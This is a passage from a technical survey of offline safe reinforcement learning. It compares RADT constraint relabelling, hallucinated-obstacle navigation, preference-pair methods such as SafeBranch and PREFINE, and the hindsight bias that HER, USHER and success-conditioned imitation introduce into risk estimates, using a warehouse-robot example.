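- The token $i_b$ announces the avoid-regions $b_1,\dots,b_n$. Each one lists the lower and upper bounds of a box in the state space, and so gives both its position and its size.
- The token $i_g$ announces the goal state $g$, and $e$ ends the prompt.

At deployment the user fills in the goal and the regions and always sets $z=1$. The prompt can hold any number of regions of any size, so the user can add a new hazard without retraining the agent.

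The training loss combines the squared error between the predicted and recorded actions with a term that rewards the network for correctly predicting, at each step, whether the current state lies inside a region.

Imitating random motion sounds like a poor way to get purposeful behaviour, but the prompt changes what the network imitates. Squared error pulls the prediction toward the average of the recorded actions that fit the prompt. Among random motions that happened to end at $g$, most of the jitter cancels and the drift toward $g$ remains. Among those that also stayed out of $b_1$, the average should bend around it. (Averaging can also backfire. If half of the motions passed on the left and half on the right, their average points at the box.)

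The relabelling works as follows.

1. Take the last state of the trajectory as its goal.
2. In a first pass, draw $n$ boxes at random positions, with random widths up to a maximum. Set $z=1$ if no recorded state lies in any of them, and $z=0$ otherwise.
3. In a second pass, copy the trajectory and keep drawing new boxes until $z$ takes the opposite value.

Every trajectory then appears twice with identical states and actions, once with boxes that it avoided and once with at least one box that it entered. For the robot's straight four-metre drive down the aisle, the first pass might put a box in the next aisle, which gives $z=1$. The second pass would draw boxes until one landed on the robot's path.

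The token $z$ labels a whole trajectory, and such labels give inaccurate estimates of a new policy's risk. RADT uses $z$ only to select which recorded behaviour to imitate, not to estimate risk. However, conditioning on success introduces its own bias when chance affects the outcome.

A trajectory that runs straight past a box teaches the agent little about going around obstacles, so for the robot arm, Li and Zitnik place boxes where the trajectory seems to wrap around them. They compute two outlines of the recorded states, a convex hull, which bridges any indentations, and a concave hull, which follows them. Points on the concave hull but not the convex hull mark an indentation, and they centre the box somewhere between the two points at its opening. This contour-based placement raised the best success rate and delayed overfitting. In the mazes, they use uniform random placement instead,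 but never inside a wall, so that the network doesn't confuse walls with regions the agent could enter.

### The reaching arm

In the first experiment, a simulated arm moves its gripper to a random goal while a box at a random position marks a forbidden region, which the arm can pass through. The training data are two million steps of random motion, and the relabelled boxes are at most 0.16 wide in the simulator's units. The tests use boxes up to 0.24 wide.

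Li and Zitnik compared RADT with three other offline methods. AM-Lag learns the value of actions for each goal and subtracts a penalty for constraint costs. RbSL combines imitation with a recovery policy. WGCSL learns to reach goals but has no explicit way to avoid hazards. AM-Lag and RbSL receive only the centre of the box and learn its size through the cost function, so Li and Zitnik retrained them on new data for each width. They did not retrain RADT. Cost is the share of steps spent inside the box, and success is the share of episodes that reach the goal. The figures are averages over three training runs, with 60 test episodes each.

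| Box width | RADT cost | AM-Lag cost | RbSL cost | WGCSL cost | RADT success | AM-Lag success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.362 | 0.462 | 0.989 | 0.950 |
| 0.18 | 0.107 | 0.110 | 0.484 | 0.513 | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| 0.20 | 0.164 | 0.255 | 0.571 | 0.588 | 0.983 | 0.955 |
| 0.22 | 0.247 | 0.387 | 0.640 | 0.699 | 0.989 | 0.944 |
| 0.24 | 0.409 | 0.457 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 1.000 | 0.964 |

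At the training width, RADT's cost is more than four times AM-Lag's, though RADT reaches the goal slightly more often. Li and Zitnik call the two comparable, which understates the difference in cost. RADT does best at intermediate widths. At a width of 0.20, its cost is 35.7% below that of a rival trained for exactly that width. At 0.24, the advantage shrinks to about 10%, and RADT spends 41% of its steps inside the box it is supposed to avoid. RADT's cost is 89% lower than WGCSL's at the smallest width but only 44% lower at the largest.

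The random data seems to cause part of the trouble with large boxes. When the team replaced 30% of the data with expert demonstrations, AM-Lag's cost at the largest width fell from 0.457 to 0.323, but its success rate also fell, from 0.964 to 0.833. RADT's cost fell too, while its success rate at that width dropped from 1.0 to 0.794. Li and Zitnik suggest that the experts take a wide path around the box, and that an agent copying them sometimes runs out of its 50 steps.

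To test how much relabelling the boxes contributes, the team trained RADT on the boxes that were in the simulator when the arm moved, keeping the goal relabelling and the success token. Cost rose from 0.049 to 0.372 at the training width and from 0.409 to 0.784 at the largest width, with little change in success. So without new boxes, RADT is about as bad at avoidance as RbSL. Because the ablation removes the contour placement and the pairing together, it can't show which matters more. In separate ablations at the training width, cost rose to 0.464 when the region tokens gave position but not size, and to 0.629 without the success token.

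The ablation also doesn't show whether the transformer is needed. A critic that took the box's size as part of $\psi$ and trained on relabelled costs would not need retraining for each width either. The comparison with AM-Lag doesn't include such a critic.

RADT was trained offline, but Li and Zitnik used new interaction with the simulator to choose which version to keep. They saved a version every 100 training steps, 100 in all, and ran each one in the simulator. Among the versions whose success rate was within 0.05 of the best, they kept the one with the lowest cost. They chose versions of the methods they compared it with in the same way. For the warehouse engineers, the same procedure would mean running a hundred partly trained controllers near the cart.

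### The mazes

The second experiment varies the number of regions. A point-like agent crosses a maze with solid walls and circular avoid-regions that it can enter. For the single-region test RADT trained with one region, and for all the others with three. The team again retrained the rivals for each number. These are the results in the U-shaped maze, with cost as a percentage of steps:

| Regions | RADT cost | AM-Lag cost | WGCSL cost | RADT success | AM-Lag success |
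|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 92.8% | 89.3% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 86.8% | 64.5% |
| 5 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 85.3% | 76.0% |
| 7 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 14.5 | 83.2% | 77.7% |
| 10 | 16.3 | 16.2 | not tested | 92.3% | 82.0% |
| 15 | 23.7 | 21.6 | not tested | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| 20 | 29.3 | 24.4 | not tested | 91.2% | 79.0% |

RADT reaches the goal more often than AM-Lag at every number of regions. It also avoids the regions better when there are few of them, but that advantage is gone at seven, and from 15 on AM-Lag is clearly better. With seven regions, RADT's cost (the share of steps spent inside a region) is 12.7%, not much below the 14.5% of WGCSL, which has no explicit means of avoidance. Some of that cost may be unavoidable, because many circles in a small maze overlap and leave little room to pass. In two larger mazes with dead ends, RADT again reaches the goal more often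 than AM-Lag throughout. Its cost is lower than AM-Lag's with three regions in the easier maze (3.1% against 4.5%), but slightly higher with three and with seven regions in the harder one.

The share of steps spent inside a region is a lenient measure for a safety constraint. A run that enters the region for two steps out of 200 scores 1%, and a slow detour lowers the score further even though the violation is the same. Li and Zitnik chose this measure because a count of steps inside the region would favour an agent that rushes straight through. They also didn't want to rank avoidance above reaching the goal, which makes sense for a construction zone that a driver would prefer to avoid but could drive through.

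In stricter repeats of some tests, each run ended at its first violation. In the U-shaped maze, RADT then failed in 10% of runs with one region to avoid, 34% with three and 56% with five. AM-Lag failed in 11%, 34% and 51%. Both agents failed far too often to be used where a violation would mean hitting a person.

RADT also handled regions that varied in number, size, shape and position at once. In an open space with two to four random rectangles, it violated the constraint on 2.1% of steps, compared with 3.8% for AM-Lag, and the two had nearly equal success. The result was less certain in a version of the U-shaped maze that supplied states, goals and regions as images. RADT violated the constraint on 1.1% of steps there, compared with 1.6% for AM-Lag, but the spread between training runs was about as large as these values.

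### Cell reprogramming

In the third experiment, an agent tries to turn one type of cell into another by changing the activity of its genes. Some intermediate states carry risks, such as the formation of tumours. Li and Zitnik used a published model of heart development in mice. The model has 15 genes, each on or off, which gives 32,768 possible states. An action flips one gene. The model then updates ten randomly chosen genes in turn according to its logical rules, so the same action can lead to different states.

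The team recorded 60,000 random steps and cut them into trajectories of 30 steps each. Each avoid-region was a single state drawn from the eight most common in the data. About half of the trajectories missed the chosen state on the first pass, so the team skipped the second pass.

The goal in every run was the *first heart field* state. For each starting state, the team ran RADT 200 times without an avoid-region, found the intermediate state it visited most, and ran it 200 more times with that state in the prompt as the avoid-region. Every run reached the goal. From one starting state, RADT had always passed through the same intermediate state. When prompted to avoid it, RADT never visited it and took a route through two other intermediates. From a second starting state, where chance played a larger part, RADT visited the forbidden state less often but still sometimes entered it. In the third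 case, the forbidden state was the starting state, which no policy can avoid, but RADT left it after three steps instead of five.

This shows that the relabelling also works with discrete states and random transitions, in a small model with one goal. It provides little evidence of how RADT compares with other methods, because the team used a crude conversion to adapt AM-Lag and RbSL to discrete actions. Both performed poorly, but the team concedes that better conversions exist.

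### Imaginary obstacles around real motion

Learning from hallucination, which imagines solid obstacles that would have made a recorded drive the best plan, has results from physical robots.

The version in *Toward Agile Maneuvers in Highly Constrained Spaces* treats the floor that the robot's body covered as free and everything else as solid, which creates the tightest possible tunnel around the robot's path. The recorded command is the only one that works inside it. A program then computes what the robot's laser scanner would have measured in this tunnel, and a small network learns to output the recorded speed and turning rate from that scan. All of the training data came from less than four minutes of simulated driving.

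The network has trained only on tunnels, so the software also has to draw an imaginary one at run time, around the route that a coarse planner proposes. For each laser beam, the network receives the real distance or the distance to the imaginary tunnel's wall, whichever is shorter.

On a physical course with gaps about 1.3 times the size of the robot, this controller finished nine of ten runs without touching anything and had one gentle collision, averaging 45.8 seconds. The robot's standard planner failed all ten runs. A network that imitated a human driver on the same course had two collision-free runs, and a planner tuned from a human demonstration had eight but took 74.1 seconds.

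The hallucination-trained network had help from a separate checker, which simulated noisy versions of each command, adjusted the robot's speed according to how many would cause a collision, and replaced unsafe commands with a recovery manoeuvre. The imitation network had the same surrounding modules, though, so the difference between nine clean runs and two reflects what the networks had learned.

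Drawing tunnels at run time makes the robot needlessly cautious in open space. *Agile Robot Navigation through Hallucinated Learning and Sober Deployment* (Xiao, Liu and Stone, 2020) removed this step by looking for a *minimal* set of obstacles, meaning that removing any part of it would open up a better plan. If a robot turned a corner on an empty floor, the set must include an obstacle at the inside of the corner, because otherwise cutting the corner would be shorter. The obstacle must also extend far enough to block every shorter route around its other side. The method builds such a barrier for each turn and adds random obstacles, so the network trains on surroundings that look more like real ones.

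Both methods depend on geometric rules designed for a particular kind of robot. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *From Agile Ground to Aerial Navigation*, instead learn where to place obstacles. A network takes a recorded plan and outputs probability distributions for the positions and sizes of ten obstacles. An ordinary motion planner then computes the best plan around obstacles drawn from those distributions. Training adjusts the distributions until the planner reproduces the recorded plan, and penalizes obstacles that are too close to the path or to each other.

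Wang and colleagues compared all three methods in 300 simulated courses, using training data with different top speeds. With slow data, at 0.4 metres per second, the methods were about equal, at 13 to 14 seconds per course. The tunnel method failed on faster data because a tunnel doesn't determine how fast to drive through it. The minimal-obstacle method still worked at 1 metre per second, taking 8.5 seconds, compared with 8.3 for learned placement. Only learned placement worked with data at 2 metres per second, but its time barely improved, to 8.1 seconds. The difference was larger on a physical course, where the best version of the tunnel method took 78.4 seconds, minimal-obstacle 50.6 and learned placement 41.1.

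The same team tested learned placement on a simulated drone in a randomly generated forest, where each of ten flights lasted until the drone crashed. With learned placement, the drone flew for 193 seconds on average, compared with 102 for a conventional planner, but it scored lower on a measure of success and path efficiency (0.56 compared with 0.74). It survived longer largely because it flew more slowly, since the distance before a crash rose only from 174 to 213 metres. Results also varied enormously between flights.

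Moving obstacles are harder because a generator has to produce whole paths for them. An earlier learned generator tended to repeat the same few paths. *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (LfH-CP) therefore learns only *critical points*, the place and time at which an obstacle must be present for the recorded plan to be nearly optimal. The first phase keeps the obstacles present throughout and finds the places. The second phase gradually shortens each obstacle's presence to a single moment. A simple program then sends obstacles through each critical point in random directions at 1 to 2 metres per second and discards any path that would hit the robot. Each recorded plan yields fifty sets of obstacle paths.

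The new training data was much more varied. The LfH-CP team divided the possible combinations of an obstacle's distance, bearing, speed and heading into bins, and the new data filled 62% of them, compared with 11% for the earlier generator. Navigation improved less. In 120 simulated trials per planner, the new planner succeeded in 30.8% and the old one in 22.5%. That difference of ten runs is only about one and a half standard errors if the trials are independent. The new planner did worse than the old one on the hardest courses. The team names as one limitation that the method considers only a few obstacles at a time, while the test courses are crowded.

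Another limitation in the warehouse would be that the imaginary cart keeps its course whatever the robot does, while a real worker might stop or step aside.

All of these methods produce safe examples in dangerous settings, not violations. These examples suit a network that learns by copying good driving, but not a safety critic.

### Changing the action instead of the constraint

Relabelling can reuse the recorded next state because the action stays the same. If an engineer asks what would have happened had the robot braked, the action changes, so the next state must be obtained another way. Two methods from 2026 do this very differently.

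Both train on pairs of actions with a loss borrowed from language-model training, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). For a situation $h$, a preferred action $y^+$ and a rejected action $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid h)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy and $\beta$ sets how strongly the pairs count. Reducing the loss makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss contains no next state, so knowledge about outcomes enters only through the choice of which action to prefer.

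*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated household agents controlled by a vision-language model. Such an agent might finish cooking and leave the burner on. When a run breaks one of the benchmark's formal safety conditions, a second model identifies the step responsible and writes a short piece of advice. The software returns the simulator to that step, and the agent uses the advice to propose another action. Lee and colleagues then delete the advice and store the old and new actions as a pair for the same situation. A language model discards pairs whose new action could not be executed, would not fix the problem, or would make sense only to someone who had read the advice.

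After training, the agent safely completed nine of 32 test tasks, up from one. Its total completions, safe or not, fell from 21 to 19. Preference training on whole safe and unsafe trajectories produced no safe completions, which supports the idea of pairing actions at a single step, but imitating safe behaviour alone produced seven. The team also used the same 32 tasks to choose which version of each model to keep. With unfamiliar target objects, the agent's safe completion rate rose from 4.8% to 46.9%, compared with 43.4% for imitation.

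To determine what an unrecorded action leads to, SafeBranch needs a simulator that it can restore exactly to an earlier state, and formal conditions that identify a hazard. A real kitchen cannot be restored this way after a pan catches fire. Lee and colleagues did not test a physical robot, but they suggest that a human operator could intercept an unsafe proposal before the robot carries it out and supply a safer one.

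*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) uses no simulator during training. It starts with a policy that earns high reward but ignores safety, plus 100 safe and 20 unsafe recorded trajectories. At each recorded state, the current policy proposes an alternative action. Without testing the alternative, the method assumes it is worse than the recorded action if the trajectory was safe, and better if the trajectory was unsafe.

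That assumption is often wrong, because a safe trajectory can contain careless actions and an unsafe one contains many harmless actions. Verma and colleagues require only that the ordering hold on average over a trajectory. But their alternative trajectory combines new actions with the old states, which no environment would produce, because a different first action would have led to a different second state.

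In the paper's own check on two simulated runners, the share of comparisons with mismatched labels fell during training from about 70% to 62% on one and from 54% to 38% on the other. The paper does not clearly define a mismatch, but it treats these figures as label noise. Mismatch rates were even higher when the alternatives were taken from similar recorded states, where available.

Even so, the trained policies were much safer. PREFINE kept the average cost within the limit on 11 of 12 simulated tasks, all except CarCircle, where the cost was 1.23 times the limit. Simply imitating the safe trajectories met the limit on only six. PREFINE's policies were probably safer because half of every pair is a recorded action from a trajectory with a known total cost, so the loss still pulls the policy toward safe recordings and away from unsafe ones. The reward collapsed without an extra imitation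 term, which keeps the policy from forgetting its task. Even with this term, the drop in reward ranged from none on AntVelocity to more than half on BallRun, where the score fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

The warehouse log has no unsafe trajectories, so only the half of PREFINE's loss for safe trajectories would apply. Every action that differed from the recorded one would count as worse, including braking hard in front of the cart.

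## Does choosing the constraint in hindsight distort the estimated risk?

RADT's training procedure draws hazard boxes until one lands on the recorded path, so the choice of hazard depends on the path. This does no harm if the same actions always lead to the same path. But if chance affected the path, the procedure can create *hindsight bias*, in which a hazard enters the data because the robot happened to hit it, and the critic learns to overestimate the probability of hitting it.

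For example, a robot turns into an aisle with a damp floor 100 times, from the same state and with the same command. It can end up in any of ten cells, and on 10 trips it slips into the leftmost one. A hazard in that cell would have caused 10 violations in 100 trips, so the true risk is 0.10. If the engineers place a hazard only where the robot ended up, every row with a hazard in the leftmost cell comes from a trip that ended there, and the estimated risk is 1.0. The estimate would be the same if the robot had slipped into that cell only once.

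### Two theorems about hindsight replay

The theory comes from research on goals. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) analysed the version of Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) that replaces a goal with a state the agent reached later in the same trajectory. They proved one theorem in its favour and one against it.

The favourable theorem covers deterministic environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other and its exploration gives every action a nonzero probability. HER is then an unbiased form of Q-learning, and with finitely many states its only solution is the correct value function. Q-learning needs $s'$ to follow $P(s' \mid s,a)$ whatever the goal is. HER puts this at risk because it picks the goal using what came after $s$ and $a$, including $s'$. But if $s$ and $a$ already determine $s'$, knowing the goal adds no information about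 it. Relabelling then changes only how often each combination of state, action and goal appears in training, which affects how much each error counts but not which values are correct. The conditions on reachability and exploration ensure that every combination appears.

"Deterministic" here means deterministic given the recorded state. If the log doesn't record where the floor is wet, a slip is random given the critic's inputs, even though it follows ordinary physics.

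For the other theorem, Blier and Ollivier take any finite environment and add an action that moves the agent to a uniformly random state and freezes it there permanently. This jump is a poor way to reach any particular goal, but it looks excellent in hindsight because the agent stays where it lands and HER picks that state as the goal. Suppose there are 100 states, the original goals are uniformly distributed, the agent jumps equally often under each of them, and HER replaces 80% of the goals. The jump reaches its stated goal in all of the relabelled rows and 1% of the others, which makes its overall success rate 80.2% when the true rate is 1%. Blier and Ollivier prove that HER overestimates the value of the jump for every goal and every state in which the agent isn't yet frozen.

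They also tested this in simulation, on a four-dimensional space whose edges wrap around. With the freezing jump available, HER failed to learn the task, while the same kind of learner without relabelling succeeded. In six dimensions without the jump, HER did well, while the learner without relabelling almost never reached a goal by chance and learned nothing.

Blier and Ollivier's algorithm, δ-DQN, avoids the bias by splitting the update into two parts. One raises the value of whatever goal the current state achieves, and the other passes values backwards along the transition for a goal drawn independently of that transition. The estimates are unbiased even when outcomes are random, but they vary more. δ-DQN failed on the wrap-around task above 15 dimensions and on a simulated task of pushing a cube with a robot arm, both of which HER could learn.

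Hazards are easier than goals to choose without looking at the outcome, because a forbidden zone covers an area while a goal is close to a single point. A goal drawn blindly would rarely match the outcome, so HER selects goals from the outcome instead. (*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists uniform random goals as an older alternative.) In the damp aisle, a cell drawn blindly matches the robot's final cell on one trip in ten, which already gives plenty of violations.

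### How pairing changes the estimate

RADT's pairing of a violated hazard with an avoided one can still inflate the estimated risk. In the aisle, it gives each trip the cell where the robot ended up, plus one cell drawn uniformly at random from the other nine. The left cell then appears in 10 violating rows, from the 10 left slips, and in about 10 safe rows, because each of the other 90 trips has a one-in-nine chance of drawing it. The estimated risk is about 10 out of 20, but the robot slipped left on only 10 of the 100 trips.

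| Cells used for each trip | Rows with a hazard on the left: violated | Avoided | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cell reached | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The cell reached and one of the other nine | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| The same, with avoided rows counted nine times | 10 | 90 | 0.10 |
| All ten cells | 10 | 90 | 0.10 |

The correction follows from counting rows. Let $p$ be the true probability of violating a given constraint after a given state and action. If the procedure creates $k_1$ rows for each violation and $k_0$ for each trip that avoided the hazard, the critic learns

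$$\tilde p = \frac{k_1\,p}{k_1\,p + k_0\,(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \frac{k_1}{k_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The procedure multiplies the odds of a violation by $k_1/k_0$. Pairing has $k_1 = 1$ and $k_0 = 1/9$, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. If $p$ is 0 or 1, the probability stays the same, which agrees with the theorem for deterministic environments.

Weighting each row by $1/k_1$ or $1/k_0$ restores the true odds. If the engineers know only the overall share of violations, $q$ under blind draws and $\tilde q$ in the training data, the equivalent weights are $q/\tilde q$ for violations and $(1-q)/(1-\tilde q)$ for the other rows. In the aisle example, these weights are 0.2 and 1.8, again a ratio of nine. The engineers can measure $q$ by drawing zones blindly once and counting the violations.

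One pair of weights is enough only if every trip is equally likely to hit a blindly drawn zone. With boxes of random size and trips of different lengths, some trips hit far more zones than others, so the weights have to vary by trip. If a trip has probability $h$ of hitting a blindly drawn zone, its violated row needs weight $h$ and its avoided row $1-h$. Pairing draws the violated zone only from the zones that the trip violates, which makes each of them $1/h$ times as likely as under a blind draw, and the weight $h$ cancels this factor. The weight has to multiply the row's whole training error, not just its label, because the one-step target of an avoided row contains the critic's estimate at the next state.

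The same arithmetic applies to any scheme that trains the critic on a higher proportion of violations than really occurs, such as storing unsafe transitions separately and replaying them more often. *Improvements on Hindsight Learning* (2018) uses this kind of weight for a replay method that samples informative transitions more often. A transition $i$ picked with probability $P(i)$ from a store of $N$ gets weight $1/(N\,P(i))$.

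The engineers don't need weights if they choose the hazard without using the outcome. They can place any number of zones on the floor in front of the robot, which they can locate from the recorded state and action. They can also place zones on cells that the robot entered on other trips. Both choices produce more violations than scattering zones over the whole warehouse, and neither depends on the $s'$ in the row being labelled.

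An uncorrected critic exaggerates risk, which can make a robot too cautious or lead it to choose the more dangerous of two routes. With ten cells, pairing raises the estimate for a true risk of 0.05 to 0.32, so a filter that blocks actions with an estimated risk above 0.3 would block this one. The robot might then hardly move on a damp floor. For the choice of route, suppose one route crosses a single spot with a risk of 25%, and another crosses five spots with a risk of 5% each, or 22.6% in total. After pairing, the estimated risk is 75% for the first route and 86% for the second, so the robot takes the first.

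### USHER's importance weights

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados et al., 2022) describes a survivorship bias in HER that arises when reaching a goal depends on nothing going wrong. In its example, a simulated robot can take a short route past a spot with a 75% chance of stopping it. HER picks states beyond that spot as goals only for runs where the robot got through, because a robot that gets stuck never reaches them. This bias makes the robot take the short route.

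Hindsight bias makes a critic overestimate risk when the relabelled event is the violation, and underestimate it when the relabelled event is reaching a goal and the danger lies on the way there. An agent that relabels both its goals and its hazards can make both errors.

USHER measures the bias with Bayes' rule. Let $f(g \mid s,a)$ be the probability that hindsight will pick goal $g$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $f(g \mid s')$ the same probability once the next state is known. (The full version also takes into account the policy's own goal and the number of steps left.) Among rows with hindsight goal $g$, the next state follows

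$$P(s' \mid s,a,g) = \frac{f(g \mid s')}{f(g \mid s,a)}\;P(s' \mid s,a).$$

In the damp aisle, with hazards in place of goals, $f(\text{left} \mid \text{slipped left})$ is 1 and $f(\text{left} \mid s,a)$ is 0.1. Their ratio is 10, which raises the risk from 0.10 to 1.0.

Dividing by this ratio isn't enough, because if a hazard appears only where the robot hit it, there are no avoided rows to weight. USHER therefore mixes in goals drawn uniformly, in a proportion $\alpha$, and gives each row the weight

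$$W = \frac{f(g \mid s,a)}{\alpha\, f(g \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha)\, f(g \mid s')}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixture for the left cell contains 55% violations. Weighting the violated rows by 0.18 and the avoided rows by 2 brings this back to 10%.

In practice nobody knows $f$, so a second output of the critic network learns it. The critic also takes two goals as inputs, the one the policy pursues and the one that determines the reward, because the states the robot will visit depend on the policy's goal. For hazards, these would be the zone the policy is avoiding and the zone used for the label.

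The published algorithm can underestimate the risk of rare hazards. The formula for $W$ assumes that uniform draws supply the same share $\alpha$ of the rows for every goal. But the share varies, because uniform draws pick all goals equally often while hindsight picks common outcomes more often. In the aisle, both pick the left cell with probability 0.1, so the estimate is correct. If the robot slipped left on only 1% of trips, the algorithm would put the risk at about 0.1%, roughly nine times too low, ignoring the rows that keep their original goal. Replacing $f(g \mid s,a)$ in the denominator with the uniform probability of drawing $g$ removes the error.

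Schramm and colleagues also keep the weights between $1/(1+c)$ and $1+c$, because extreme weights make training noisy. They found that $c \approx 0.3$ worked best, and that the limit caused negligible bias in most of their environments once $c$ exceeded 1. At $c = 0.3$, the estimate for the left cell would be 0.42, much closer to the uncorrected 0.55 than to the true 0.10.

Even so, USHER did clearly better than HER in most of the random environments:

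- At a simulated traffic light, HER learned to run the red light and USHER learned to wait.
- With the freezing jump, HER always jumped, while USHER learned to reach its goals.
- A simulated robot had to throw a ball to a target with a 50% chance of wind. USHER succeeded 75% of the time and HER 55%.
- A simulated wheeled robot had a short route that was sometimes blocked. HER drove into the obstacle again and again and succeeded about half the time. USHER hit it once, went around, and succeeded nearly every time.

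On a physical version of the wheeled robot, USHER reached six of ten goals when the route was blocked, and HER reached four. That is too few runs to tell the methods apart. The robot was also replaying action sequences computed in simulation, without reacting to what happened. On three deterministic robot-arm tasks, USHER matched HER, so the weights do little harm to performance where HER has no bias to correct, but they require about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

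The proof behind USHER assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the next state. The throwing task breaks this assumption, because the wind stays the same for a whole episode and the robot can't observe it. USHER underestimated its reward on this task, and Schramm and colleagues suspect that the broken assumption was the reason.

### Other corrections

An earlier method, ARCHER (Lanka and Wu, 2018), adjusts the rewards instead. Lanka and Wu attribute the bias to HER replaying an action under a new goal, even though the policy would probably have acted differently with that goal. They multiply real and hindsight rewards by different constants so that hindsight rewards are numerically larger. For instance, if each failed step earns −1, a real failure might count as −2 and a hindsight failure as −0.5.

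In tests on two simulated robot arms, with five random seeds each, ARCHER learned faster than plain HER with several kinds of reward, though HER sometimes caught up in the end. Reversing the constants slowed learning.

The speed-up probably has little to do with hindsight bias, because an off-policy critic can learn from actions its policy would not have chosen. Both arms also run in a physics simulator of the kind for which Blier and Ollivier's theorem shows no bias. For a safety critic, larger hindsight labels would distort the estimated risk further. Doubling every relabelled violation in the paired aisle data would raise the estimate from 0.50 to 1.0.

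Schramm and colleagues reject another method, Bias-Corrected HER, because its proof assumes that the next state is independent of the goal, and choosing the goal in hindsight violates that assumption. More recent work has made the problem easier to test. *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data, includes a maze with teleporters. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) explains that each teleporter sends the agent to a random exit, and one exit is a dead end. With one type of recorded data, the best of six methods reached 44% of its goals in this maze. Another method reached only 9% there, although it reached 50% in a giant maze without teleporters, where the other five reached none. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the teleporter maze to test whether its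 method resists what it calls "lucky sample bias".

### Policies that imitate lucky successes

RADT underestimates risk because some of the successful trajectories it imitates avoided the hazard by luck. It has no critic that could exaggerate the risk.

Suppose the recorded robot squeezed past the worker's cart on half of its trips and went around it on the other half. Squeezing past causes a collision 10% of the time and going around never does, so 5% of all trips end in a collision. The successful trips are the 45% that squeezed past safely and the 50% that went around. A policy that imitates these successes therefore squeezes past 47% of the time (45/95) and collides on 4.7% of trips, which is barely below the original 5%, even though always going around would prevent every collision.

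RADT's paired labels don't cause this. In the damp aisle, each of the 90 trips that missed the left cell is equally likely to have that cell chosen as the one it avoided, so the successes keep their true proportions. (With boxes of random size, trips that cover more floor get somewhat too much weight.) Pairing changes the ratio of successes to failures, which biases a critic but not a policy that imitates only successes.

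Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an exact account of how much such a policy can gain. If the recorded policy $\pi_0$ chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid s)$, and the action then succeeds with probability $Q(s,a)$, the imitating policy is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)},$$

where $V(s)$ is the average success probability. Its relative advantage at each state equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of $Q$ across actions to its mean. For the cart this is $(0.05/0.95)^2$, or 0.3%. When violations are rare, every action succeeds nearly always, the ratio is tiny, and asking for success barely changes what the robot does.

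Russo also proves that imitating successes exactly can't lower the success rate below that of the recordings. The same quantity measures how far the new policy differs from the old one, so the engineers can check for this failure without driving the robot. If RADT behaves almost the same with and without the success token, the token isn't making it much safer.

The guarantee holds only if "success" means what the user really wants. Suppose squeezing past takes 12 seconds and going around takes 20, and the engineers ask for trips that were safe and took less than 15. Only squeezes that avoided a collision qualify, so the policy always squeezes past and collides on 10% of trips, twice as often as the recorded robot. Russo shows the same effect with 100 slot machines. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average but usually close to 0 or 1, and the last reliably pays about 0.9. A policy that imitates results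 above a fairly high threshold favors the reliable machine. If the threshold is very high, the policy favors the volatile machines and does worse than choosing at random.

This problem first attracted attention in policies that imitate trajectories with a high total reward, or *return*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such policies favour actions with a high best-case return over actions with a high average return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a small gambling task in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles. Among recorded trajectories that earned 1, a third took a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. A policy that imitates these trajectories earns $-2.5/3 + 2/3$, or about −0.17, on average, however much data it is trained on.

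Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can reliably achieve a target only if selecting trajectories by that target leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Relabelling a critic likewise requires that selecting trajectories by the constraint leave those probabilities unchanged. Their method, ESPER, groups trajectories so that knowing the group doesn't help predict the next state, then trains the policy on each group's average return. For the cart, this would mean grouping trips by the route the robot took and giving every squeeze the same 90% score, whether or not it ended well. ESPER earned the full 1.0 on the gambling task, where an ordinary return-conditioned policy averaged −0.02. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it won 81% of games, compared with 57%. However, ESPER depends on learning a good model of the dynamics, and its training can be unstable.

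A little randomness does not always do much damage. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove for finite environments that policies of this type are nearly optimal when the dynamics are close enough to deterministic. How close is close enough depends on the data. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound the shortfall from the target return by

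$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\right)H^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step deviates from its usual outcome, $\alpha_f$ is the share of recordings that achieved the target, and $H$ is the number of steps. In one of their examples, a good action succeeds 99% of the time and a bad one 1%, but the recorded policy chose the good action only 1% of the time. Successes then come equally from skill and from luck, and a policy that imitates them chooses the good action half the time.

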